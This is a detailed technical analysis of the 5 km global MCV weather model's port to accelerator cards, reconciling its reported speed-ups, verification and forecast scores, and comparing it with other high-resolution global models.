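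A model can avoid slow writing as SD3 does, by dividing its processes (running copies of the program) into groups and having one member of each group write for the others. If a single process wrote one file for the whole model, all the data would have to pass through it. Separate files for every process would avoid that, but a forecast on 3,840 cards with 40 snapshots would then produce more than 150,000 files, and the storage system would spend much of its time creating them. Another program converts SD3's files directly into forecast products without first joining them.

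MCV may have written at under 0.6 GB per second before because a single process did all the writing, though slow storage could also explain it. Bu credits the improvement to the flash storage and joint work with CMA's modellers. The machine can probably write much faster than MCV now does, because SD3 wrote its restart files there at about 200 GB per second, ten times MCV's new speed, with 6.4 times as many cards.

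### Making sense of the reported speed-ups

The published speed-ups range from 10% to 200 times, mostly because they measure different things. 三北 reports that tuning raised the use of computing resources by 10%, made the communication module 3.7 times faster, and improved input and output by more than 30%. The 10% could mean a tenth more than before or ten percentage points, but the gain is fairly small either way.

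For communication, 赵 reports an overall improvement of about three times. This fits the 3.7, because the Chinese phrase can mean an *increase* of three times the original speed. A module that runs at 3.7 times its old speed has gained 2.7 times that speed, or about three. The 3.7 could also apply to one module and the three to all communication. The difference hardly affects the forecast. If a part that takes a fraction $p$ of the running time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by

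$$S = \frac{1}{1 - p + p/s}$$

If communication took 30% of the time, a 3.7-fold speedup in communication would make the whole forecast 1.28 times as fast, and a threefold speedup would make it 1.25 times as fast.

The figures for input and output are harder to reconcile. Both 中科曙光 and 焦 (2026), in *全球未来10天天气，多久能算出来？*, report that storage became about 30 times more efficient, which agrees well with the 36-fold fall from six minutes to ten seconds. An improvement of "over 30%" agrees with neither figure and is most likely a slip for "over 30 times". It could be right if it covers all input and output, but by the same formula, writing would then have taken only about 24% of the total input and output time beforehand. That is unlikely in a forecast that reads its starting state once and writes dozens of snapshots.

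As a hypothetical example of how these gains might combine, suppose an early version on the cards spent 45 minutes calculating, 30 minutes communicating and four hours writing six-hourly snapshots, a total of five and a quarter hours. Calculating 1.1 times as fast, communicating 3.7 times as fast and writing 36 times as fast would cut the total to 56 minutes, with faster writing accounting for 90% of the time saved. The real proportions are unknown, but at six minutes per snapshot the run could hardly have met its target without faster storage.

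证券时报 compares 21 hours on ordinary processors with less than an hour on the cards and calls this an improvement of more than 20 times. The arithmetic is correct, but the number of ordinary processors is unpublished. If CMA used the roughly 9,500 cores estimated earlier, and they were similar to those in the Sugon 8000, the 3,840 cards had well over 100 times their memory bandwidth. A gain of only about 20 times would then mean that the cards lost much of this advantage, presumably to communication, kernel starts and small patches. Ordinary processors also have relatively large caches (small stores of fast memory on the chip), so they read from main memory less often. The 21 hours may also include slow writing of output, which would take four hours with six-hourly snapshots at the old speed.

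陶 quotes Bu as saying that the team achieved a 200-fold acceleration, far more than the gain in memory bandwidth. This figure doesn't fit the others. It can't be the speed-up of the whole forecast over CMA's ordinary processors, because the forecast would then have taken up to 200 hours on them, more than eight days. It might describe a single routine, or a comparison with the first, untuned version on the cards. But Bu seems to be summing up the whole effort, so the simplest explanation is that "200" is a slip for "20". A 20-fold speed-up would also be well above the 4.5-fold difference in memory bandwidth between one card and one of the machine's ordinary processors, which may be the comparison Bu had in mind.

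## How the results were checked, and how good the forecasts are

CMA and Sugon had to show that MCV produces the same numbers on accelerator cards as on ordinary processors. This is separate from whether its forecasts match the weather, but some accounts confuse the two. 陶, for example, cites a forecast-quality score as evidence that the ported model calculates correctly. The evidence that the port is correct looks fairly strong, although only one outlet describes the checks in detail. Much less is public about forecast quality, because team members have described the results only in general terms.

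### From single routines to ten-day maps

According to 三北, the engineers tested separate parts of the program, ran the whole model, compared checksums of the results, and plotted ten-day forecasts.

三北 doesn't explain how the separate parts were tested, but a recent port of the Japanese regional model CReSS gives a good idea of how such tests work. Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026) describe the port, much of it done by an AI agent, in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code*. They simulated a real typhoon from September 2022 on ordinary processors and saved the inputs and outputs of the 162 blocks of code that the simulation used. Then they ran the accelerator version of each block on the saved inputs and checked that every output value matched the saved one to within one part in 100,000.

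Hoshino and colleagues tested each block on data saved from the last time it ran in a 360-step simulation, because a test on the starting state could miss behaviour that appears only once the weather has developed. Random numbers are even worse test inputs, and *Lessons learned in a decade of research software engineering GPU applications* (2020) warns that they can give a false sense of correctness. Even realistic tests can't cover every situation. The CReSS team still ran into failures when it put the tested blocks back together, so a port also needs runs of the whole model.

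A *checksum* is a short number that a program calculates from all the bits in a file. Changing even one bit almost certainly changes the checksum, so engineers can check whether two files of hundreds of gigabytes match by comparing their checksums. But a mismatch doesn't show where the files differ or by how much, so the engineers then have to go back to testing separate parts.

The reason the team also needed the plots is less obvious. If the checksums match for all ten days, maps from the two versions must be identical too. Plots could still reveal faults that both versions share, such as the outline of the cube in the pressure field. Or the team may have compared checksums only over a shorter run. A full comparison at 5 km would take an estimated 21 hours on CMA's ordinary processors, and it is unclear whether anyone has done one.

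### Agreement to the last bit

三北 reports that the results from the two kinds of processor had to be identical bit for bit. 中科曙光 and Xinhua write only that the results are "strictly consistent", and Jiang told 证券时报 that they agree with those from ordinary processors. Either description could refer to a bit-for-bit check or a looser one.

Most ports to accelerator cards don't meet this standard, mainly because computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. An accelerator card splits a long sum among thousands of calculations that finish in an unpredictable order. According to *A novel algorithm for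 GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025), a simple program that adds up lists of numbers this way may not give the same answer twice on the same card.

Another cause is the *fused multiply-add*, an instruction that calculates $a \times b + c$ and rounds only once, at the end. If each result is rounded to three digits, $1.23 \times 1.23 = 1.5129$ becomes 1.51, and subtracting 1.51 leaves 0. The fused version keeps the full product until the subtraction and gives 0.0029. The fused result is more accurate, but compilers for different processors use the instruction in different places, so their results can differ.

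Functions such as exponentials and logarithms also cause mismatches. Processors approximate them with simpler operations, and each manufacturer's maths library does so differently. Weather models often use these functions, for example to calculate how much water vapour the air can hold at a given temperature.

These differences are tiny, but they can move a value across one of a model's many thresholds. One block of CReSS, for example, applies a formula only if the temperature is 233.16 K or lower. At one point, the ordinary processor calculated 233.16002 K and the accelerator 233.16000 K, which are neighbouring values in FP32, so only the accelerator applied the formula. Hoshino and colleagues found differences above their limit in five of the 162 blocks, each at a single point, and the model's developers judged all five acceptable.

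Tiny differences also grow, because the atmosphere is chaotic. In double precision, neighbouring values near 280 K are about $6 \times 10^{-14}$ K apart. A difference of that size has to double 44 times to reach 1 K, which would take five and a half days at an illustrative rate of one doubling every three hours. Two correct versions of a model could therefore produce visibly different maps by day ten, and the engineers would have to work out whether rounding or a bug was responsible.

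The main benefit of requiring the two versions to produce identical bits is that any difference is a bug, and engineers can trace it to the first routine where it appears. *Additional key features required for different directives based porting approaches* (2019) describes errors in OpenACC directives and compiler faults as common in production codes, and hard to track down once the results have diverged.

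### How the team may have done it, and the cost in speed

Arteaga, Fuhrer and Hoefler (2014) worked on the two most difficult sources of mismatch, sums and maths functions, in *Designing Bit-Reproducible Portable High-Performance Applications*. Sums should be less of a problem for MCV than for many models, because its core avoids global sums and a halo exchange only copies values. The ocean model in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) reproduces a stored run exactly on one accelerator but only to within rounding on several, because the order in which they combine their sums can vary.

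The usual remedy for maths functions is to replace the manufacturers' libraries with one that performs the same operations in the same order on all hardware. In *Bit-reproducibilty on GPU-accelerated Fortran*, a thread on a programmers' forum, LoicReynier tested a library based on Arteaga's work. With fused operations switched off, the library gave identical results on ordinary processors and on accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, but it was three to four times slower than the standard functions.

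Another user in the thread was porting a weather model with the same library and reported identical results on Sugon's ordinary processors and its accelerators. The post doesn't name the model, but it may well be MCV, because the post links to a code repository under the name "qingu", which is also Jiang's given name.

If maths functions took a tenth of the running time, making them 3.5 times slower would lengthen the whole forecast by a quarter, say from 48 minutes to an hour. The actual slowdown could be smaller, because the cards may do some of the extra arithmetic while they wait for memory. For the same reason, switching off fused operations should add little to the running time.

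CMA and Sugon haven't said whether the timed run used these slower settings. The engineers could have used them to check the port, then switched to faster ones for the forecast. That would be reasonable, but the program that produced the forecast in under an hour would then differ slightly from the one that passed the test.

In *Reproducible climate and weather simulations*, Charpilloz, Arteaga and colleagues (2017) achieved full, bit-for-bit agreement for COSMO, a European regional weather model, though only in some set-ups. Such agreement is useful for more than debugging. Schär (2020) describes a prototype in which climate researchers rerun a simulation when they need its details, rather than storing all the output. A bit-reproducible model gives them the same simulation on different hardware.

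A good port doesn't have to give identical results. ICON's developers use a statistical test that allows small differences. They run the model several times on ordinary processors, changing the last digits of the input, to see how much rounding alone can change each variable. The accelerator version passes if its results fall within that range. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) compares a year of simulation on an accelerator with the same year on ordinary processors. The sea surface temperatures differed by only 0.0001 °C on average.

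三北 writes that the bit-for-bit check guarantees "zero deviation" in forecast accuracy. This can only mean that the port adds no error of its own. If MCV's cloud formula produces too little rain on ordinary processors, a perfect port will produce exactly the same amount on the accelerator cards. To measure the forecast's accuracy, CMA has to compare it with observed weather.

### Scoring a forecast

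The only score the team has mentioned is the *anomaly correlation coefficient* (ACC). An anomaly is the difference between a value and the normal for that place and time of year. Forecasters most often calculate the ACC for the height at which the air pressure is 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, because variations in this height show the large highs and lows that steer the weather.

If $f_i$ is the forecast at point $i$, $o_i$ the observed value and $c_i$ the normal one, then

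$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - c_i)(o_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - c_i)^2 \;\sum_i w_i\,(o_i - c_i)^2}}$$

The weights $w_i$ account for the different areas that the points represent. The "observed" values usually come from data assimilation. Subtracting the normal values makes the test harder, because otherwise a forecast would get a high score just for having low heights near the poles and high ones in the tropics.

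Suppose the forecast anomalies at four points of equal weight are 60, −30, 20 and −10 metres, and the observed ones are 50, −40, 10 and 20. The sum of the products is $3000 + 1200 + 200 - 200 = 4200$. The squares add up to 5,000 for the forecast and 4,600 for the observations, so

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{4200}{\sqrt{5000 \times 4600}} \approx 0.88$$

The forecast has the wrong sign at the last point but still scores well, because it gets the two largest anomalies about right. Some centres first subtract the average anomaly over the area, which would give a score of 0.86 here, so small differences in method affect comparisons between centres.

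By convention, a forecast is usable as long as its ACC is at least 0.6. The choice is partly a matter of forecasters' experience, but a simple calculation shows why it is reasonable. If the forecast and observed anomalies have the same typical size $\sigma$, the average squared error is

$$2\sigma^2\,(1 - \text{ACC})$$

Always predicting normal conditions would give an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. The model's average squared error equals this at an ACC of 0.5 and is 20% smaller at 0.6. The *usable forecast length* is the number of days before the average ACC drops below 0.6.

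The ACC measures the pattern of the anomalies but not their strength. If all four forecast anomalies in the example were half as large, the ACC would still be 0.88, although the typical error would rise from 17 to 20 metres. A model that makes every storm too weak can therefore still have a high ACC.

### What is public about MCV's forecasts

陶 reports that the ACC of the 5 km model is in line with international standards. This could mean that MCV scores about as well as other centres' models, or only that it meets some accepted minimum. The article doesn't give the ACC value, the variable it was calculated for or the forecast day. The day matters because the same ACC would be much more impressive on day eight than on day three.

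Li Xingliang told 证券时报 that MCV's predictability in winter at 5 km is comparable with the international level. Winter is the easier season for this score in the northern hemisphere, because the large highs and lows are stronger and models predict them well. Much of China's most dangerous rain falls in summer, from storms that are harder to predict, and most typhoons come in summer and autumn. A good winter score is encouraging, but it provides little evidence of how well MCV forecasts the weather for which CMA most wants a finer grid.

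The batch quality check is hard to judge too, because the number of forecasts, their dates and the pass mark are unpublished. Weather services often test a new model on a few weeks from each of the four seasons, but the Swiss weather service ran ICON regularly from summer 2021 until May 2024, when ICON replaced its old model. ICON was slightly better than the old model for rain, temperature and wind, and slightly worse for cloud cover. MCV may have a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses, which a single pass mark would not show.

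The number of forecasts matters because scores vary a lot from day to day. Suppose MCV and another model typically differ by an ACC of 0.05 on a given day, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. Over 60 forecasts, the average difference would have a random error of about $0.05/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.0065, and more if neighbouring days resemble each other. A lead of less than about 0.013 could therefore be chance. If the ACC is falling by 0.1 a day, a lead of that size equals about three hours of usable forecast.

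The new speed makes such a test practical. Sixty ten-day forecasts would take about 60 hours on the 3,840 cards, compared with more than seven weeks at 21 hours each.

The source of the starting states is also unclear. The September accounts don't mention an assimilation system for MCV at 5 km, and the winter forecasts were probably run after the weather had happened. If the team used starting states from ECMWF, for example, part of a good score would be due to ECMWF's observations and assimilation. Starting two models from the same states is a fair way to compare them, but it doesn't show how well CMA's complete system would perform.

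For comparison, Li, Tian and Jia (2019), in *Key Forecasting Skill Scores of Leading Operational Centres*, projected that the leading centres' forecast length for the 500-hectopascal height would reach 8.5 days by 2025 and 10.5 days by 2035. For high-resolution models, the projections were only 7.6 and 8.4 days. Both sets of figures extrapolate past progress, and the gap between them shows how much forecast length depends on its definition. 证券时报 describes MCV as close to the national target of a 5 km model with nine days of usable forecasts. If "close" refers to the days as well as the grid, MCV might be slightly below nine days.

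Matching the best centres would be a large step for CMA. *世界气象中心履职路径及发展状况对比* (张, 吕 and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of the world's main forecasting centres, found that Chinese numerical forecasts still trailed those of ECMWF, Britain and Japan. A better model could narrow the gap, but scores also depend strongly on the starting state, which a finer grid alone does little to improve. MCV could plausibly match some of the major centres in winter, but the public evidence isn't enough to show that it matches ECMWF.

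### Benefits of a 5 km grid

Chen Qiying, chief scientist of the modelling centre, expects forecasts of heavy rain to improve most clearly. Chen told 证券时报 that at 12.5 km the model often predicted only moderate rain before a rainstorm, but at 5 km it can predict a rainstorm or heavier rain. In Chinese forecasts, moderate rain means 10 to 25 mm in a day, and a rainstorm means at least 50 mm.

Averaging explains part of this. Suppose 80 mm falls on an area 5 km square and 5 mm on everything around it. A box 12.5 km wide has an area of about 156 square kilometres, so its average is

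$$\frac{25 \times 80 + 131 \times 5}{156} \approx 17 \text{ mm}$$

A perfect forecast on the coarse grid would therefore show moderate rain, while a 5 km grid could show the full 80 mm. The coarse grid also smooths out the rising air that produces the rain, so a real coarse forecast may show even less. The 5 km model could still put the 80 mm in the wrong place, and Chen gave no figures for how often it gets the location right.

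Typhoon forecasts should improve too. In 郑's report, Chen says that the 12.5 km model predicts typhoon tracks fairly well but makes the storms too weak. The track depends mostly on winds over hundreds of kilometres around the storm, which a coarse grid represents well. The strength depends on the ring of violent thunderstorms around the eye. This ring may be only 10 to 20 km wide, which is one or two points on a 12.5 km grid and two to four on a 5 km grid.

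Models generally need about six to eight grid intervals across a feature to give it a realistic strength. By this rule, the smallest weather systems that the 5 km model represents well are 30–40 km across, down from 75–100 km. That is fine enough for a typhoon's main rain bands but not for its innermost ring, so even this model will probably underestimate some of the strongest typhoons.

Mountains and coastlines also become more realistic, which helps most when they determine where rain falls. Li Xingliang gave the example of heavy rain in Zhengzhou, which models with 50 km and 10 km grid spacing could not represent accurately. That rainfall would be a good test case for MCV, but the article doesn't mention a 5 km rerun.

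### Storms that only partly fit on the grid

The rising current in an ordinary thunderstorm is often only a few kilometres wide, so a 5 km grid can represent a large cluster of storms but not the currents inside it. Modellers call this range of grid spacings the *grey zone*.

On coarser grids, a parameterisation handles these storms. It assumes that each grid box contains many small rising currents and estimates their combined effect on temperature, humidity and rain. The assumption is reasonable for a box 50 km wide, but at 5 km a single storm may fill one box while the next has none.

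If the modellers leave the formula on, it and the model's own rising air may both respond to the same instability. The formula often produces light rain too early in the day and uses up the energy that a stronger storm would need. If they switch it off, the model has to lift air across whole grid boxes before rain can form. Storms then tend to start late and become too large and too intense. A compromise is to weaken the formula as the grid gets finer, so that it represents only the motion that the grid misses.

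The team hasn't published which option MCV uses. This matters for the heavy-rain forecasts because switching off the formula can produce more intense rain at any grid spacing in this range. Without a separate test, it would be hard to know how much of the improvement Chen describes comes from the grid and how much from changes to the physics. A 3 km grid, which the team has also tried, reduces the problem but is still within the grey zone.

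### Why a finer forecast can score worse

A detailed forecast can score worse than a vague one, even when it is more useful. Suppose 50 mm of rain falls in one of ten 5 km boxes in a row, and none falls in the rest. A detailed model predicts the 50 mm but puts it one box away. A smoother model predicts 5 mm in every box, and a third forecast has no rain.

| | Typical error, box by box | Average rain | Highest value | Boxes above 25 mm |
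|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | – | 5 mm | 50 mm | 1 |
| Fine forecast, one box off | 22 mm | 5 mm | 50 mm | 1 |
| Smooth forecast | 15 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm | 0 |
| No rain | 16 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm | 0 |

The fine forecast is the only one of the three that would have warned anyone of 50 mm of rain, but it scores worst when judged box by box. It loses points for missing the storm where it happened and again for predicting one where it didn't, which forecasters call the *double penalty*.

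*Neighbourhood methods* avoid this by comparing forecasts and observations over an area. *Research Progress of Neighborhood Methods for Numerical Weather Forecast Verification* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides them into several groups. The last three columns of the table correspond to the main ones, which compare the average over the area, the highest value, or the share of boxes above a threshold. The average can't distinguish the fine forecast from the smooth one, but the other two can, so Zhuang and colleagues advise choosing the method to suit the purpose. The size of the area matters too, since a 5 km error is minor for a province but could put the rain in the wrong river valley.

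Daily totals can also hide errors. If 60 mm of rain falls in one hour, it may flood a city, but the same amount spread evenly over a day probably won't. Chen, Li and Zhao recommend also checking how often it rains, how hard, and at what time of day the rain peaks (*A Review and Outlook of Verification and Evaluation of Precipitation Forecast*, 2021). These checks would help reveal the grey-zone problem of storms that start too early or too late. Lu, Sun and colleagues built a Chinese system that adds checks on how rain develops, because they consider the traditional methods inadequate for high-resolution models (*Verification and Evaluation System of Regional High Resolution Numerical Weather Prediction*, 2024).

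The double penalty hardly affects the ACC of the 500-hectopascal height, because that field is smooth. Weather centres also usually compare it on a grid of 1.5 degrees, or about 167 km, which removes nearly all the detail that a 5 km model adds. The ACC is therefore a good check of how well MCV handles large-scale weather, but a 12.5 km model could score just as well.

Experience with earlier upgrades doesn't settle the matter either. *新しいメソ数値予報モデル* describes the Japan Meteorological Agency's plan to refine its regional model from 10 km to 5 km after getting a faster computer in March 2006. The agency expected better rain forecasts because the finer grid could represent terrain in more detail and capture smaller weather systems. It also doubled the number of forecasts from four to eight a day, so that forecasters would have more recent observations to work with. A comparison of the service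 before and after would have combined the effects of both changes.

CMA could isolate the effect of grid spacing by running MCV at 12.5 km and 5 km from the same starting states for a whole summer and scoring both over the same areas. The coarser runs would add only about a sixteenth to the computing. The team could also compare predicted central pressure and strongest winds with observations for typhoons, and score rain forecasts using a neighbourhood method with hourly data.

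## How the run compares with other global models

The technology press made the boldest claims about the Zhengzhou run. 三北 and IT Home both reported that it was the first to compute a ten-day global forecast at 5 km within an hour, and that it surpassed the best operational system, ECMWF's at 9 km. Other sources made milder claims. 中科曙光 and 河南日报 reported only that the run met the usual international time limit for operational forecasts, and 赵 placed the model in the world's "first tier".

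The claim is wrong if it refers to computing speed. A model on another Chinese supercomputer had already run faster on a 5 km grid in 2024, and an American model had run faster on a finer grid in 2023. The comparison with ECMWF is also uneven, because the Sugon run was a test, while ECMWF has to deliver forecasts every day.

### Operational models

三北 gives the grid spacings of the ECMWF, American, German and Chinese models as of September 2026. The other four figures date from 2025, and those services may have refined their grids since. The last column uses the cube rule to show how much computing each forecast needs compared with one at 5 km, assuming the same model and number of levels.

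| Service | Global model | Grid spacing | Computing relative to 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Bharat Forecast System | 6 km | 58% |
| South Korea | KIM | 8 km | 24% |
| ECMWF | IFS | 9 km | 17% |
| Britain (Met Office) | Unified Model | 10 km | 13% |
| China (CMA) | CMA-GFS | 12.5 km | 6% |
| United States (NOAA) | GFS | 13 km | 6% |
| Germany (DWD) | ICON | 13 km | 6% |
| Japan | GSM | 13 km | 6% |

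India launched a 6 km system in May 2025, and South Korea moved from 12 km to 8 km the same month, so ECMWF's 9 km was not the finest operational spacing when CMA and Sugon announced their result. A 5 km service would still be finer than all three, but only 1 km finer than India's, compared with 4 km finer than ECMWF's.

Running times are harder to compare because most services publish when their forecasts reach users, not how long the calculation takes. ECMWF delivers its ten days of output over 40 minutes, and the American standard allows 85 minutes for the calculation. The Indian system reportedly takes about four hours. If that figure covers only the forecast calculation, MCV did nearly twice the work in a quarter of the time.

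A forecasting center can also use computing time to run more forecasts instead of a finer grid. ECMWF runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts plus an unperturbed one, all at 9 km. By the cube rule, these 51 forecasts together need about as much computing as nine forecasts at 5 km. ECMWF could presumably run a single 5 km forecast today, but it has chosen to use its computing to estimate uncertainty.

Li Xingliang told Tao that a grid spacing of 5 km is a compromise. Researchers can run models at 1 to 3 km or finer, Li said, but a weather service has to consider cost and efficiency. Li also expects the other main centres to move towards 5 km next, so any Chinese lead in grid spacing may not last long.

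### Finer forecasts that already run every day

TianJi has issued forecasts from SD3 since 2021. According to Liang and colleagues, the model starts a new ten-day global forecast twice a day, and had done so for five years without interruption. Its grid points are 6 km apart on average, but TianJi stretches the grid so that they are 2.5 km apart over China and much further apart on the other side of the world.

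Each of these forecasts needs about 1.2 times as much computing as MCV's uniform 5 km forecast, ignoring differences between the two models. The stretched grid has 14.2 million columns, compared with about 24 million for MCV, but its most closely spaced points require a time step half as long across the whole globe. Liang and colleagues give no running time for the daily forecasts, so their results don't contradict the claim that the Sugon forecast took under an hour. But they show that five years before the Zhengzhou announcement, a Chinese model was producing regular global forecasts at a finer resolution than ECMWF's. TianJi uses AI forecasts to steer its large-scale weather, so SD3 isn't a purely physical system.

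ECMWF runs a finer model every day for Destination Earth, a European Union programme to build detailed simulations of the planet. This version of IFS has a grid spacing of about 4.4 km and forecasts about four days ahead. ECMWF runs it as an experimental service alongside its main forecast. Because of the shorter range, it needs only about 60% of the computing of a ten-day forecast at 5 km, by the cube rule.

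Klocke and colleagues report that a research version of IFS, run at 4.4 km and coupled to an ocean model, simulated about 100 days per day on 100 nodes of ordinary processors. At that rate, a ten-day forecast would take nearly two and a half hours. This is much slower than the MCV run, which took under an hour, but the IFS run used only a small part of one German machine.

### Research runs

The fastest and highest-resolution global runs come from research teams, which can use most of a supercomputer for a short time. They report speed in simulated days per day of computing. Dividing 14,400, the number of minutes in ten days, by that speed gives the number of minutes a ten-day forecast would take.

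| Model and year | Grid spacing | Simulated days per day | Time for ten days | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCV, 2026 | 5 km | 240 or more | 60 minutes or less | 3,840 accelerator cards |
| CESM, 2024 | 5 km | 340 | 42 minutes | 101,800 Sunway processors |
| NICAM, by 2025 | 3.5 km | about 365 | 39 minutes | 40,960 nodes of Fugaku |
| SCREAM, 2023 | 3.25 km | 458.2 | 31 minutes | 32,768 accelerator cards |
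| ARP-GEM2, 2026 | 2.6 km | 200 | 72 minutes | 110 nodes of ordinary processors |
| SD3, 2026 | 1.5 km | 205.7 | 70 minutes | 24,576 accelerator cards |
| ICON, 2025 | 1.25 km | 145.7 | 99 minutes | 20,480 accelerator–processor chips |

The three models that take longer than an hour have much finer grids than MCV. By the cube rule, each simulated day takes seven times as much computing at 2.6 km as at 5 km, 37 times as much at 1.5 km and 64 times as much at 1.25 km.

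#### The earlier Chinese run at 5 km

The closest precedent is the Chinese work described in *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024). The team ported CESM, a widely used American climate model, to a new Sunway supercomputer in about three weeks. The atmosphere alone ran at 340 simulated days per day on a 5 km grid. With a 3 km ocean, sea ice and land included, the model ran at 222 simulated days per day, or 65 minutes for ten simulated days. Before the port, the coupled model ran at only 1.79 simulated days per day.

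This was a climate model rather than a weather forecast, a difference that matters for forecast quality but hardly for computing time. Climate models step the same kind of equations forward, and MCV's hour doesn't seem to include the data assimilation that would distinguish a real forecast.

Duan and colleagues left start-up and output out of their timing, while MCV's hour may include them. The 42 minutes leave 18 minutes of that hour, and MCV would need about seven to write a snapshot every six simulated hours. The Sunway run also used a hydrostatic core, which takes less computation. But SCREAM, a non-hydrostatic model, ran even faster on a finer grid, so the hydrostatic core isn't a fair reason to discount the Sunway run.

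The Zhengzhou run used 3,840 cards, about one twenty-sixth the number of processors in the Sunway run, and each card did the work of about 19 Sunway processors. A weather service could reserve that many cards twice a day much more easily than an entire national supercomputer.

#### SCREAM

SCREAM, short for Simple Cloud-Resolving E3SM Atmosphere Model, is part of E3SM, a climate modelling project of the US Department of Energy. Its developers wanted a model that could represent large storms directly and still simulate decades. They wrote it from scratch in C++ over about five years, for machines with accelerator cards.

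In 2023 they ran it on Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, using 8,192 nodes with four cards each, or about 87% of the machine's cards. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Pulling clouds into focus* (2023) gives the speed as 1.25 simulated years per day. At that rate, a 40-year climate simulation takes about a month. The run won the first Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling.

SCREAM's grid has 128 levels and points 3.25 km apart, though its parameterisations use a coarser grid of about 4.9 km to save time. Running nearly all of Frontier for half an hour also uses a lot of energy. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the machine's rated power that SCREAM simulates 0.78 days per megawatt-hour, so a ten-day forecast would take about 13 megawatt-hours.

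The team ran four 40-day simulations, one for each season. According to E3SM's *Modeling at Exascale* (2025), the model reproduced storm systems over the United States realistically, but its winds near the ground were too strong at the sites the team checked, and its lower atmosphere was too dry over much of the tropics.

Two speeds have been published for SCREAM, 458.2 and 419.5 simulated days per day. The higher one agrees with the prize paper, *The Simple Cloud-Resolving E3SM Atmosphere Model Running on the Frontier Exascale System* (Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which reports 1.26 simulated years per day, or 460 days. Klocke and colleagues use 458, and Hu and colleagues use 460.

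The lower figure, about 1.15 simulated years per day, may include more of the model. In February 2023, E3SM (2023) reported 384.1 simulated days per day for the atmosphere alone. It reported a speed 29% lower for the full model with land and ice, which would be about 273 days per day. Newswise's *LLNL scientists among finalists for new Gordon Bell climate modeling award* reports that the team later made its entry 54% faster. Applying that increase to the full model's speed gives about 420 simulated days per day, or 1.15 years.

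This isn't conclusive, because "29% slower" could also mean that the full model took 29% longer. Its speed would then have been 298, and a 54% improvement would give 459, almost exactly the higher figure. The choice between the two figures makes little difference to the comparison with MCV, since ten days take 31 minutes at the higher speed and 34 at the lower.

#### ICON

In 2025, Klocke and colleagues used the ICON model to simulate the atmosphere at 1.25 km resolution together with the ocean, sea ice, vegetation and the carbon that moves between them. The atmospheric grid had 336 million columns and 90 levels. The model ran on about 85% of JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Jülich, Germany.

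The team ran the atmosphere and land on the accelerators in JUPITER's GH200 chips, and the ocean on the chips' ordinary processors, which would otherwise have been mostly idle. The ocean changes slowly and exchanges data with the atmosphere only once every ten simulated minutes, so the two parts could run at the same time, and the ocean added almost nothing to the running time.

The timing covers only three simulated hours, which took 74 seconds at 145.7 simulated days per day. The team excluded start-up and wrote no weather data during the run, only the model's full state at the end. At the speed they measured, saving the ocean's share of that state would take another 35 seconds. They expect output to matter less in longer runs, because separate processes can write it while the model continues.

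The 99 minutes for ten days is therefore an extrapolation from just over a minute of computing. SD3's 70 minutes is also an extrapolation, from a single simulated day that took seven minutes. Liang and colleagues themselves criticise short record runs, because a model that is fast for a minute may still crash after a week. They prefer to measure a run by multiplying the number of values the model calculates by the hours it simulates. By that measure, SD3's five years of forecasts are more than 10,000 times as large as the ICON run. One ten-day MCV forecast would be between four and five times as large as the ICON run, assuming 91 levels and ten variables.

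#### A French model on 110 nodes

A 5 km forecast may not need accelerator cards. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026) describes 124 years of climate simulated at 2.6 km with ARP-GEM2, a model from the French weather service, Météo-France. The model ran at 200 simulated days per day on 110 nodes of ECMWF's computer, which have 14,080 ordinary processor cores in total. The whole project used about 2% of Météo-France's annual computing budget.

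A ten-day forecast at this speed uses about 17,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one core working for one hour). By the cube rule, the same forecast at 5 km would use about 2,400. Jiang's estimate for MCV was 100,000 units for two hours, which is 200,000 core-hours if the units are cores. In that case, MCV would need about 80 times as much processor time at the same grid spacing.

Most of the gap probably comes from the numerical method. ARP-GEM2 is hydrostatic and, like GRAPES, takes long time steps with a semi-implicit semi-Lagrangian scheme. This scheme needs a global solve, but on only 110 nodes that evidently doesn't slow the model much.

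The French result doesn't show that CMA chose badly, because CMA also wants to use MCV regionally on much finer grids, for which a hydrostatic model is unsuitable. Saint-Martin and colleagues also judged ARP-GEM2 by its average climate, which it simulated well, and not by ten-day forecasts. But for a global forecast at 5 km alone, a model that needs less computation and runs on ordinary processors looks like a serious alternative.

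### Computing done per card

A rough score for how much each accelerator card achieves is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{simulated days per day}}{(\text{grid spacing in km})^3 \times \text{number of cards}}$$

Dividing by the cube of the grid spacing gives a higher result for a finer grid. For MCV, 240 divided by 125 (the cube of its spacing) and by 3,840 is 0.0005. Klocke and colleagues use the same cube rule to compare ICON with earlier models.

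| Model | Score | Columns per card | Score relative to MCV, adjusted for levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM | 0.0004 | 1,700 | 1.1 |
| MCV | 0.0005 | 5,300–6,250 | 1 |
| SD3 | 0.0025 | 9,200 | 5 |
| ICON | 0.0036 | 16,400 | 7 |

MCV scores slightly higher than SCREAM before accounting for the number of vertical levels. SCREAM has 128 levels. If MCV has 91, as assumed here, SCREAM scores higher after accounting for them. MCV would need about 104 levels to match SCREAM's score.

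The scores rise with the number of columns per card, partly because cards run inefficiently on small patches, as SD3's scaling tests showed. ICON scored 0.0082 on 2,048 chips, more than twice its score on 20,480. So SCREAM's score is low mostly because its team spread the grid very thinly to get the highest possible speed.

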